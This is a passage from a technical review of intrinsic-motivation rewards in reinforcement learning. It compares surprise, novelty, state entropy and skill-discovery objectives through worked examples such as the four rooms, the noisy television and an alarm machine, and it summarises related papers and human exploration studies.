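METRA's reward for the policy contains the first term but not the second, which Zheng and colleagues call the "anti-exploration term". Suppose there are two skills, left and right, with z equal to −1 or +1, and the agent moves a distance m in the correct direction. METRA's reward is m. The full bound gives m − log cosh(m), which is 0.82 bits at m = 1 and just under 1 bit at m = 3. It can never exceed 1 bit, because the second term brings back the ceiling of log N. The name fits because, under the full bound, moving further adds almost nothing once the direction is clear.

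Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF). It trains its features on the full bound and its policy on METRA's reward. CSF performed about as well as METRA on most of their tasks, which involved exploring, reaching goals and combining skills. But when they put the second term back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills. Performance also collapsed when they replaced the product Δφᵀz with other ways of scoring how well a transition matches a skill.

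Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising mutual information can still produce strong skill-discovery methods. Their experiments support this for learning features, where METRA's appeal to Wasserstein distance appears unnecessary. The experiments don't show that mutual information is enough as a reward, however well the agent estimates it. Zheng and colleagues describe the reward that worked as a lower bound on one mutual information minus another, an objective known as an information bottleneck. This objective still belongs to information theory, but the agent is no longer simply maximising I(s,s';z). It is rewarded for how far it moves through the features, which is much closer to what Park and colleagues intended.

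### What a set of skills can supply in theory

Even an agent that maximised mutual information perfectly would not have a skill for every task. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved this in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by treating each policy as a point. The point's position is given by the fraction of time the policy spends in each state, so in an environment with three states, every policy lies in a triangle. The environment's rules may make parts of the triangle unreachable, and the policies that remain possible fill a polygon.

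If a task's reward depends only on the state, the average reward is a weighted sum of the three fractions. Such a sum always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie. Every corner is also optimal for some reward, so an ideal set of skills would include a policy for each corner.

The mutual information between skills and states can be written as the average KL divergence between each skill's distribution and the average of them all:

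I(s;z) = E_z[KL(p(s|z)‖p(s))]

Maximising the mutual information between skills and states pushes the skills' state distributions as far as possible from their average, and so into the corners of the set of distributions that policies can achieve. Every skill is therefore the best possible policy for some task. This doesn't guarantee that the skill is useful, since the task might be to stay on one particular square.

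The skills occupy only some of the corners, because they must all be equally far from the average and each new skill adds another condition that the average has to satisfy. Unless several corners happen to be at the right distance, the number of distinct skills cannot exceed the number of states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there can be over a million corners, but this limit allows at most ten skills. In one environment with three states, the best set had only two skills. Adding more labels, or using continuous ones, produces duplicate skills. An agent that handles a new task by picking its best existing skill will therefore often do worse than the best policy.

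Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that maximising mutual information places the average of the skills where its largest KL divergence from any possible policy is as small as it can be, much as a fire station might be sited to minimise the distance to the furthest house. Suppose an agent starts from this average and an adversary then picks the task. This starting point minimises the sum of the reward the agent still misses after adapting and the KL divergence between its new distribution over states and its starting one.

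The theorem assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly, but a real agent adjusts the weights of a network and has to explore to learn how they affect which states it visits. The proof also gives every skill its own parameters, whereas in practice skills share a network that may be unable to represent some policies. The guarantee applies to an agent that starts from the mixture of all its skills, so it does not cover the common practice of picking the best skill and fine-tuning it.

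## Whether the three families measure the same thing

Researchers in all three families write their rewards in terms of entropy, but a room that earns an agent the highest possible reward under one family's formula can earn it nothing under another's. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, takes roughly the view that the families are versions of one idea, and treats empowerment and several other accounts of intrinsic motivation as ways of maximising entropy under different constraints.

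### One form, different subtractions

Side by side, the main measures are

state entropy = H(s)

skill objective = H(s) − H(s|z)

information gain = H(s'|s,a) − H(s'|s,a,θ)

where θ again stands for the true dynamics. State entropy subtracts nothing, so variety of every kind counts. The skill objective subtracts whatever stays uncertain within a skill. Information gain starts from the agent's uncertainty about the result of an action and subtracts the noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the dynamics. Expected surprisal is the first term of the information gain with nothing subtracted.

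*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) compares prediction error with empowerment. If the agent's action frequencies are fixed, the mutual information behind empowerment is H(s'|s) − H(s'|s,a). An agent that seeks prediction error, measured as surprisal, maximises the subtracted term, H(s'|s,a). It therefore looks for actions with unpredictable results, which an agent that seeks empowerment avoids.

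If all these entropies came from one joint distribution, the measures would add up exactly:

H(s') = I(s';s) + I(s';a|s) + I(s';θ|s,a) + H(s'|s,a,θ)

State entropy would then have four parts: what can be predicted about the next state from the current one, what knowing the action adds, what knowing the dynamics would add, and noise. Suppose an agent walks clockwise around a ring of 1,024 rooms, one room per step. Its state entropy is 10 bits, and all 10 belong to the first part because the current room determines the next. An agent that stays at a panel and keeps pressing different buttons may have much lower state entropy, but most of that entropy comes from its choice of actions.

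The analogy does not hold in practice, because the entropies come from different distributions. State entropy describes the states the agent visits over a long period. Information gain describes the agent's possibly mistaken beliefs about a single step. The skill objective depends on how often the agent uses each skill, a frequency the designer often fixes.

The result also depends on the time span measured. Belikov gives an example that amounts to a lamp that lights only if the agent's last two button presses were different. If the agent chooses between two buttons at random and its current state doesn't show the previous press, neither press alone helps predict whether the lamp will light, so the one-step mutual information is zero. The two presses together determine whether it lights, so the two-step mutual information is 1 bit.

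### Four rooms

Suppose an agent stays in one of four rooms and looks at the room's contents at every step, so its state is what it sees. The first room has a still picture that the agent already knows. The second has a box holding one of four equally likely objects. The object never changes, but the agent has not yet seen it. The third has a television that shows one of eight equally likely pictures at each step, and the agent knows these odds. The fourth has a panel with four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. The agent knows the wiring and presses the buttons equally often.

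| Room | Expected surprisal | Information gain | State entropy | Mutual information between choice and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box | 2 bits, then 0 | 2 bits, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television | 3 bits every time | 0 | 3 bits | 0 |
| Panel | 0 | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The still picture scores zero on every measure. The agent predicts it with certainty, has nothing to learn from it, sees only one thing, and cannot change what it sees.

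At the first look into the box, each object has a probability of 1/4, so the surprisal is 2 bits whichever object is there. The look removes all uncertainty about the object, so the information gain is also 2 bits. After that, the agent predicts the object correctly and learns nothing more. The state entropy is zero because the object never changes, and the mutual information is zero because the agent cannot choose the object. The information gain at the first look is larger than the state entropy, which would be impossible if both came from the same distribution. The information gain measures how uncertain the agent was before the look, and the state entropy measures how much the contents of the box vary. A count bonus would still reward the first look, but one look makes almost no difference to the average over a long stay.

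The agent sees eight television pictures equally often, so the state entropy is 3 bits. Each picture also has a surprisal of 3 bits, however long the agent watches. The agent already knows the odds, so it gains no information about how the television works. Its actions don't affect which picture appears.

At the panel, the agent knows which lamp each button lights, so surprisal and information gain are both zero. Each lamp lights a quarter of the time, so the state entropy H(s) is 2 bits. If each button is treated as a skill z, the skill determines the lamp, so H(s|z) is zero and the mutual information, H(s) − H(s|z), is also 2 bits.

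Expected surprisal and information gain differ only for the television, where information gain subtracts the 3 bits of noise. State entropy and mutual information also differ only there, because mutual information subtracts the same 3 bits. The two pairs give different values for the box and the panel, because expected surprisal and information gain depend on what the agent doesn't know, while state entropy and mutual information depend on the variety in what it sees. Subtracting noise therefore doesn't turn a measure of knowledge into a measure of control.

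The television's information gain is zero only if the measure counts just what the agent learns about lasting properties of the room, such as the odds of each picture or the object in the box. Belikov uses the same term for a change in the agent's beliefs about the current hidden state of the world. On this definition, a fair die provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, at every throw, because the agent learns which face came up. The television would provide 3 bits at every step.

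The difference between state entropy and the skill objective is clearer when the agent can move between the rooms. It can then see 14 things: one still picture, one object, eight television pictures and four lamps. State entropy is highest when the agent sees each of them equally often, which gives log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. The agent then spends four sevenths of its time at the television. But it can reliably bring about only seven outcomes, because it can choose to watch television but not which picture appears. The maximum mutual information is therefore log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, which the agent reaches by having one skill for each outcome and using them equally often. It then spends one seventh of its time at the television and four sevenths at the panel.

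### Which measures deserve the name surprise

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) argue in *Novelty or Surprise?* that researchers often use "surprise" and "novelty" interchangeably, although they are different ideas. Surprise is a mismatch between what an agent expected and what it observed. An observation is novel if nothing in the agent's memory is close enough to it. A car door that is still locked after its owner has pressed the unlock button is surprising, but hardly novel. In some brain experiments, people hear a series of tones interrupted by a cow's moo, and researchers have called the response to the moo a novelty response. Barto and colleagues point out that the participants had heard cows before but didn't expect to hear one at that moment.

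Novelty without surprise is harder to find. Barto and colleagues suggest that if an agent is always predicting something, an object it has no representation of must violate its prediction. A room the agent has never visited may not surprise it, but only because its memory already contains similar rooms that let it predict the new one accurately. At most, the combination of features is new. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne called this relative novelty and distinguished it from absolute novelty, in which some feature has never occurred before.

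By these definitions, expected surprisal and information gain can both reasonably be called surprise. They differ in the television example, and in a similar one from Barto and colleagues, a screen of random "snow". Each frame has high surprisal, but the viewer soon gets bored because no frame changes their beliefs. Any rare event can also have high surprisal without changing the agent's beliefs, if all the explanations the agent is considering make it equally unlikely. Barto and colleagues accept both measures as forms of surprise and leave open which is closer to surprise in animals.

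State entropy measures the variety of states visited, not surprise or novelty. The television's eight pictures soon become familiar, but its state entropy stays at 3 bits. The reward for a single visit, −log d(s), is often called novelty because it is high for rare states. Barto and colleagues reject this usage because a memorable event that happened only once, such as a wedding (Aubret and colleagues' example), may have a low estimated probability but would be familiar if it happened again. Barto and colleagues add that a low estimated probability is high surprisal. The reward −log d(s) is the surprisal of a model that predicts states from their overall frequencies, without using the agent's current state or latest action.

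The nearest-neighbour reward in Active Pre-Training is closer to novelty in their sense, because it measures how far a new state is from states in the agent's memory. Liu and Abbeel derived it as an estimate of entropy, but at each step the agent does something much like searching its memory for similar states.

Reinforcement-learning papers often don't make these distinctions. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) gives a state and action a higher "novelty" the worse the agent's forward model predicts the result. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) lists both prediction error and state entropy as ways to estimate novelty in continuous spaces. The four rooms show that these are not interchangeable, since the first look into the box has 2 bits of surprisal and no state entropy, while the panel has no surprisal and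 2 bits of state entropy.

Mutual information between skills and states measures control, and of the measures used it is the hardest to describe as surprise. DIAYN's reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z), rises as the skill becomes less surprising given the state.

### Eighteen definitions of surprise

Even researchers who use "surprise" only for violated expectations do not agree on a formula. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts 18 definitions, some of them variants of one another, into four classes. Its opening example is someone who opens the curtains and sees snow after a forecast of warm sunshine. Suppose this person gave snow a probability of 1/100 because of the forecast, but would have given it 1/4 before learning to rely on forecasts.

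| Class | What it measures | On the snowy morning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction surprise | How unlikely or badly predicted the observation was | Snow had a probability of only 1/100 |
| Change-point detection surprise | How strongly the observation suggests that the environment has changed | Snow was 25 times as likely under the original beliefs as under the current ones |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | A mismatch that also depends on how confident the observer was | The snow is more surprising if the person was sure the forecasts were reliable |
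| Information gain surprise | How much the observation changes beliefs | The person now trusts the forecast less |

Other researchers had already divided surprise into "puzzlement" and "enlightenment". Modirshanechi and colleagues place the first three classes under puzzlement and the last under enlightenment. The agent's first look at the box produces both, while the television produces only puzzlement, at every step. The knowledge-based methods covered so far use the first and last classes. ICM rewards prediction surprise, VIME rewards information gain, and learning progress approximates information gain. State entropy and the mutual information between skills and states are not among the 18 definitions.

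Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one always rises when the other does. For example, 1 − P and −log P (surprisal) both increase as an event becomes less likely, so an experiment may be unable to show which of them better explains a person's brain activity. Information gain is different because it cannot be calculated from surprisal alone.

This test is sensible for experiments on people but too weak for choosing a reward. A reinforcement-learning agent adds up its rewards, so two measures that rank single events identically can rank sequences differently. Suppose one route includes an event with probability 1/1000 and another includes two events with probability 1/8 each. Total surprisal is about 10 bits for the first route and 6 for the second, so an agent rewarded with surprisal prefers the first. With 1 − P as the reward, the totals are 0.999 and 1.75,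 so the agent prefers the second.

Definitions in the same class can also give different values. Knowledge-based methods usually define information gain as the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is 2 bits for the first look into the box. Modirshanechi and colleagues swap the old and new beliefs in their definition of the corresponding measure, Bayesian surprise. This makes it infinite for the box, because three objects had some probability before the look and none after it.

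### Rival classifications

Aubret and colleagues define each of their three classes, surprise, novelty and skill learning, as a mutual information. Surprise is the mutual information between the next state and the true dynamics. Novelty is the mutual information between states and the agent's representation of them. Skill learning is the mutual information between a goal, or skill, and some part of the agent's path.

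Their definition of surprise, information gain, is narrower than Modirshanechi and colleagues'. Under it, the television's 3 bits are a mistake in measuring surprise, whereas Modirshanechi and colleagues would count them as genuine prediction surprise. The narrower definition is more useful for designing an agent that should learn about its environment, but the broader one more accurately describes what ICM or a pixel-predicting agent maximises.

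The definition of novelty addresses the wedding objection because it depends on whether the agent has learned to represent a state, not just on how rare the state is. But Aubret and colleagues acknowledge that most methods maximise only the entropy of states or of their representations. They knew of no reinforcement-learning method that actively and explicitly maximised the full mutual information. The definition also doesn't help with the television, where a representation that distinguishes all eight pictures still scores 3 bits.

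Empowerment's classification varies the most. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) counts it as knowledge acquisition, along with novelty and information gain, because the agent learns what it can control. Aubret and colleagues left it out of their 2023 classification because they knew of no successful use of it for exploration in complex environments. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains why it fits badly among exploration methods. Empowerment is meant to identify good states once the agent knows what its actions do there. An agent at a panel that controls many things can have high empowerment while knowing nothing about the rest of the building, and by this measure it has no reason to leave. The introduction therefore describes empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

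*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* tries to combine the two by rewarding the agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment. In small grid worlds, the agent still sought out new states, but it concentrated on places where it seemed to have more influence and avoided randomness and traps.

The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that learning progress also belongs to more than one class. Suppose an agent has visited a ledge many times but is still getting faster at climbing to it. Its competence is improving, even though the ledge is no longer novel and the agent may predict it perfectly.

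*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four earlier classifications that use three different divisions between them, and notes that none included empirical tests in a common framework.

### Two methods that fit more than one family

Srinivas and Abbeel disagree with Laskin and colleagues about where random network distillation (RND) belongs, and Aubret and colleagues list it under novelty. In the four rooms, the RND reward would behave differently from both expected surprisal and state entropy. The eight television pictures have eight fixed targets, so the predictor can learn them all and the reward fades. The same happens with the lamps and the object in the box. A high RND reward means the agent has not trained on similar observations, which is very close to Barto and colleagues' idea of novelty.

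RND uses a prediction error to measure novelty. It usually receives only the new state, while the ensemble in Disagreement receives the current state and action. Suppose an agent pulls a lever for the first time and a familiar lamp lights. The ensemble has never trained on that action, so its members may disagree, which gives the agent a reward. RND's predictor receives only a familiar view, so the reward is small. Zanger and colleagues proved that RND matches an ensemble of infinitely wide networks. If the target and predictor each have K outputs, half the average squared error has the same probability distribution as the variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. But the proof compares networks that receive the same inputs, so it doesn't establish that RND, as usually used, is knowledge-based.

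The version of State Marginal Matching with several labelled policies looks competence-based. When the target distribution is uniform, its reward consists, apart from a constant, of −log ρ_z(s), which averages to H(s|z), and log p(z|s) − log p(z), which averages to I(s;z). The sum is

H(s|z) + I(s;z) = H(s)

State Marginal Matching adds back the term that the skill objective subtracts, which is the variety of states within each skill. In the earlier example of an eight-room house, where each of four skills covers two rooms of its own, the skill objective is 2 bits. Adding the 1 bit of variety within each skill gives 3 bits, the state entropy. Several policies now share the work of covering the house, but the agent is still maximising coverage. The method is therefore data-based with or without skills, if we classify it by the quantity it rewards. Lee and colleagues suggest that earlier skill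 methods may have failed on complex tasks because they left out the term for variety within a skill.

Lee and colleagues also argue that prediction-error methods approximately maximise state entropy. They compare what each method predicts:

| Method | The network receives | The network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| State Marginal Matching | The state | The same state |
| RND | The state | A random function of the state |
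| Forward model | The state and action | The next state |
| Inverse model | The state and next state | The action |

State Marginal Matching belongs in this table because its density model can be a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short code and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error plus a penalty on the code gives an upper bound on the state's surprisal. The other methods also train a network to reduce an error while the agent looks for states where the error is high, but they lack this penalty and State Marginal Matching's averaging over past policies.

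Prediction-error methods leave out the penalty, so they can resemble state-entropy methods while the agent is still finding new things, but the two diverge as the agent's predictions improve. For example, an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct all eight television pictures perfectly, which reduces the reconstruction error to zero. The code must still specify which picture it represents, which takes 3 bits on average, so the penalty then accounts for all of the state entropy. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty may explain why their agent continues to explore after training has converged.

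## Randomness that cannot be learned

The television in the four-room example is a version of the noisy-television problem, the best-known difficulty in curiosity research. An agent rewarded for prediction error finds a screen of random images, fails to predict them, and keeps watching because each error earns a reward. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged quickly once researchers rewarded raw prediction errors in environments with randomness, and learning progress was the first proposed solution.

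The television stands for any irreducible noise. Pathak and colleagues list three sources of such noise in their paper on Disagreement: what the agent observes, how its body carries out an action (such as when a wheel slips), and the action's result, such as when the agent flips a coin. Hou and colleagues distinguish between a television that is already on and one that the agent can switch on itself. ICM's features filter out only the television that is already on.

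Like the digits of π, the screen can be unpredictable to the agent without being truly random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too limited, or missing information about the state can have the same effect as randomness.

### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues had trained agents on prediction error alone in 48 Atari games without seeing the problem, so they set up a simulated maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing anywhere else. An agent with only this extrinsic reward never found the goal. With prediction error added as an intrinsic reward, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

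The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two versions of the prediction-error reward, one with features from an inverse model, as in ICM, and one with features from a fixed random network. The television drastically slowed learning in both cases, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough.

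This failure is milder than the one in the thought experiment, where the agent never leaves the screen. The agents in the maze also had an extrinsic reward, which probably helped draw them away once they had found the goal a few times. An agent in pre-training has no such reward.

Pathak and colleagues used the same maze to test Disagreement, which rewards the agent according to how much the predictions of five models differ. Disagreement did about as well as prediction error without the television and better with it. They also ran a small test with handwritten digits, in which each episode lasted one step. An agent that starts with an image of a 0 next sees another 0, while one that starts with a 1 next sees a random image of any digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples there is nothing more to learn from either start, so a good reward should be equally low for both. Disagreement fell almost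 to zero for both, while prediction error stayed higher for the 1s.

Their third test used Atari games with "sticky" actions. At each step, the game either carried out the agent's chosen action or repeated the previous one, with equal probability. This noise affects every move, so the agent cannot avoid it by staying away from one place. Disagreement again did better than the prediction-error methods, although it started more slowly in *Pong*. Getting varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it takes less computation than using an ensemble, but it did not do as well. Protection against noise therefore depends on how well the variation among predictions represents what the agent doesn't know.

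### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Another approach is to keep prediction error and subtract an estimate of the part that will never go away. Hou and colleagues give the reward from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* as

r_int = ‖s' − ŝ'‖² − λ·Σ(s,a)

where ŝ' is the predicted next state, Σ(s,a) is an estimate of how much the outcome varies, and λ is a constant. For the lamp that is on at random half the time, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so with λ = 1 the reward is zero once the estimate is accurate. Until then the agent can still be distracted.

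*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) derives a similar reward from a different starting point. Most curiosity rewards depend only on the latest transition, but training the model on that transition can also change its predictions for earlier ones. *Curiosity-Critic* therefore starts with the total improvement that each update makes to the model's predictions for all the transitions visited so far. Like exact learning progress, this takes too much computation to calculate directly.

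They avoid this by adding up the improvements over all of training. Suppose the agent visits a transition at step 5 and training ends at step 100. The model's error on that transition may rise and fall in between, but when the changes are added together, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving the error at step 5 minus the error at step 100. If later improvements count as much as earlier ones, the agent can therefore be rewarded at each step for its current error minus the error that will remain at the end.

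The agent doesn't know that final error, so a second network, called the critic, estimates it:

r_int = e(s,a) − c(s,a)

Here e is the model's current error and c is the critic's estimate. The critic trains on the error the model makes just after each update. Setting c to zero gives the ordinary prediction-error reward. Replacing c with the single error measured after the latest update gives a one-step version of learning progress. Bhaskara and Wang argue that a critic is better than a single measurement because it averages over many noisy observations and can generalise to similar states. It can also learn faster than the world model, since it only has to estimate how hard an outcome is to predict.

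They tested the reward in a grid world with both learnable and unlearnable transitions. With this reward, the world model learned faster and became more accurate than with prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation (RND). They left out Disagreement because it needs several world models, so the experiment does not show whether the critic handles noise better than an ensemble. The reward may also work poorly for transitions that take a long time to learn. If one update hardly improves the model, the error just after the update is almost the same as before. The critic may then treat a difficult pattern as noise, which would give the agent little reward for continuing to explore it.

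Hou and colleagues tested their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, in noisy versions of the digit task, a 3D maze and several Atari games. They compared it with methods including ICM, RND and an ensemble. Its reward settled faster than theirs, and its agent explored more of the maze and got higher game scores. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that agents using many existing methods eventually leave the television, but say that noise dominates early exploration and wastes many samples. They still describe robust exploration under noise as an open problem.

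### Rare pictures and recognisable skills

Data-based methods don't measure whether the agent could have predicted a state, so a better forward model does not protect them. The television's effect on them depends on how many different pictures it shows. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a novelty reward with which an agent would not be distracted by a television flipping between a few preset images, but could be trapped forever by one showing endless new ones.

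How quickly a count bonus of 1/√N falls depends on how many pictures the television has. If it has eight, the agent has seen each about 100 times after 800 frames, and the bonus is down to about 0.1. If it has a million, almost all of the first 800 are new, and the bonus is still close to 1. Pseudo-counts and RND can reduce the problem by treating similar pictures as one, but only if their networks generalise across the pictures.

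*BAMDP Shaping* also notes that an agent rewarded only for novel states may neglect unfamiliar dynamics among states that look familiar. RND, for example, neglects them when a new lever lights a familiar lamp.

Random states attract an agent for longer when it maximizes state entropy, because the attraction does not fade as the pictures become familiar. In the four-room example, state entropy is highest when the agent spends four sevenths of its time at the television. With 900 pictures instead of eight, that share would rise to more than 99%. Estimating the entropy more accurately would not help, because the pictures are states and the objective rewards the agent for covering them.

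The designer can change what counts as a state by using an encoder that ignores the television screen. This would remove the agent's attraction to it, but Active Pre-Training's contrastive encoder learns to tell images apart. With State Marginal Matching, the designer can instead assign a low target probability to states that show the television. Both solutions require someone to know in advance that the screen is unimportant.

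Skill rewards don't depend on outcomes that no skill controls. If one of four skills takes the agent to the television and the others take it to three other rooms, the agent earns the full 2 bits, as it would if the television were a still painting. If two skills lead to the television, the discriminator can't tell them apart, and the agent earns less.

METRA, which rewards skills for ending up many steps apart, also gives the agent little reason to watch. Any picture can follow any other in one step, so the features of any two pictures can be at most 1 apart. However long the agent watches, the changing pictures can add at most 1 to its total reward.

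Competence-based methods therefore avoid the usual form of the noisy-television problem. But they also do not account for what the agent could learn from an outcome, so they can still explore badly.

### An alarm and a random display

An agent may do badly in a noise test because of its reward or because of the algorithm that trained it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) separates the two by working out which policies are optimal under each reward, without training any agents.

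They imagine a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the first step, the agent makes a choice it can't undo. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off from then on. If it presses either of two play buttons, it doesn't learn this, but the display keeps running. At each later display step, a running display shows a random colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses. These steps alternate with alarm steps, when the agent finds out whether the alarm is ringing at that moment, even if the display is off.

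The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so watching it teaches the agent nothing. The only unknown is when, if ever, the alarm will ring. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm step, 1/8 to the second, and so on.

Viteri and colleagues count one policy as exploring strictly better than another if someone with its records could imitate the records the other would have produced, whatever the truth about the alarm, but not the reverse. Inspection meets this definition. Someone with the inspecting agent's records can copy the alarm observations and toss coins to imitate the display. The reverse is impossible because, however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or never ring, so anyone who hasn't inspected can at best guess the answer.

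The table compares the rewards for inspecting with those for keeping the display on. The count bonus is calculated for an agent that keeps pressing the button for the digit 1.

| Reward | Inspect | Keep the display on |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 10,000 steps | About 200 | About 337 |
| Expected surprisal, first three steps | 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5 bits | 2 + 1 + 0.81 = 3.81 bits |
| Empowerment, long-run average per step | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
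| Information gain, first three steps | 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits | 0 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.81 bits |

The count bonus is low after inspection because the agent sees almost nothing but a blank display and a silent alarm. When the display is running, the agent sees more kinds of observation, each rarer. For any scoring period of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy under this bonus skips inspection. If the period has no end, every policy has an infinite total bonus and a long-run average of zero, so the bonus no longer distinguishes between policies.

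Surprisal at the first step is 2 bits in both modes. The inspection result comes with a random colour, so the agent sees one of four equally likely combinations. Pressing a play button also produces one of four equally likely combinations, but these contain no information about the alarm. At the second step, the random colour of the running display adds 1 bit of surprisal.

At the third step, the agent that skipped inspection gives the alarm a 1/4 chance of ringing, so it expects 0.81 bits of surprisal. The agent that inspected expects 1 bit if it knows the alarm will eventually ring and 0 bits if it knows the alarm won't, for an average of 0.5 bits. Skipping inspection thus gives the agent more surprisal, both from the display's noise and from its own ignorance about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips inspection for any discount factor between 0 and 1,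 so raising the discount factor doesn't make the agent inspect.

Empowerment leads to the same choice, but because of control rather than noise. The agent's last button press determines the digit on a running display, which gives it 1 bit of control at every display step, and the random colour adds none. Inspecting would remove this control, so empowerment favours not inspecting, even though the agent already knows what the buttons do. This result holds for the standard version of empowerment, in which the agent commits to a sequence of actions and only the final observation counts.

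### When information gain succeeds and fails

Information gain leaves out the noise. Over the first three steps, this removes 1 bit from the inspecting agent's total surprisal and 3 bits from the other agent's, which reverses their ranking. Inspection is the best choice over any finite period and under any discount factor below 1.

But the advantage disappears if the agent adds up its information gain forever without discounting. Its initial beliefs about the alarm have an entropy of 2 bits, and on average it gains all 2 bits in either mode, whatever its policy. Even an agent that never inspects becomes steadily more confident as the silence continues. After ten silent alarm steps, it gives a later ring a probability of only 1 in 1,025.

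Viteri and colleagues count this tie as a failure because their test requires accurate imitation for every possible delay, even one of a million steps. Someone who cares only about average accuracy under the agent's initial beliefs could reasonably disagree. The two standards agree when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain is then always higher for a policy that explores strictly better, so the failure in the alarm example depends on having infinitely many possible delays.

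Other measures of how much beliefs change can fail even with finitely many worlds. Suppose an agent doesn't know the values of four bits, so 16 worlds are equally likely. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. Without discounting, information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities, the agent prefers the second action. Revealing all four bits at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total reward of 15/8. Revealing one bit halves the number of possible worlds and changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so revealing three bits separately earns 3.

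Splitting a discovery into smaller steps doesn't change the expected total information gain. This is a good reason to prefer information gain to other measures of belief change, including some that also favour inspection in the alarm example.

### State entropy and DIAYN

Viteri and colleagues use separate examples for state entropy and DIAYN. The state entropy example has a start state and two end states. An unknown bit determines which end state the "test" action leads to, so taking that action reveals the bit. The "random" action leads to either end state with equal probability and reveals nothing. After either action, the agent stays in the end state it reached.

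In any given world, testing always leads to the same end state. The random action leads to each of two end states half the time, which adds 1 bit of entropy across runs, so every optimal policy chooses it. The agent sees only one end state in each run, and it cannot use the variety across runs to learn the bit's value.

The DIAYN example has two skills and three possible first actions. One action reads an unknown bit and takes the agent to a state that shows its value. The other two each lead to a different fixed state and reveal nothing about the bit. The two skills are perfectly distinguishable, and earn the maximum of 1 bit, if they lead to different fixed states or if one reads the bit and the other goes to a fixed state. If both read the bit, they end in the same state and can't be told apart.

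At most one skill can therefore read the bit, and since the agent draws its skill at random, an optimal agent reads it at most half the time. It may never read the bit, because DIAYN's objective measures how well outcomes identify skills, not what they reveal about the world, so the reward is the same either way. No transition in this example is random.

All these results concern optimal policies, not training. An agent might inspect the machine by chance early in training, so its training records could contain the answer even if its final policy never inspects. It might also never find the optimal policy. The examples are very small and contain choices the agent can't reverse, so they don't show how often such poor exploration occurs in practice. But a better optimiser would not fix it, because the optimal policies themselves explore badly.

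Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always increases when a policy explores strictly better, but they prove that no general algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy. In a planning study of 22 small sets of worlds, they used a simplified version to choose three-step policies by how well their records could be used to imitate other three-step experiments. They then measured each policy's worst error in imitating four-step experiments. The simplified score did better than a reward for squared changes in belief in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. They do not claim that the simplified score is better in general.

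### People in a random region

Researchers have long believed that people are not prone to the noisy-television problem. An earlier experiment, in *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), could not test this because its environment had no randomness. Its 12 participants searched for a goal image by clicking through ten others. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 actions on average, but the participants needed 118. A model based on seeking rarely seen images explained their choices better than models based on seeking surprise or uncertainty.

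In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) added a region of random images. They recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. The environment had 61 states, each shown as an image, and every state except the three goals had three buttons. Six states formed a path towards the goals, two were traps, and 50 made up the random region. One button in the fourth state on the path led to a random image in this region. From there, one button always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image.

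The participants knew that the three goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs and that they had to reach a goal five times. They didn't know that the path would almost certainly take them to the same goal every time. The researchers assigned the goals' values at random, so 21 of the 57 participants kept finding the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After first reaching a goal, each participant could go straight back to it or look for a better one.

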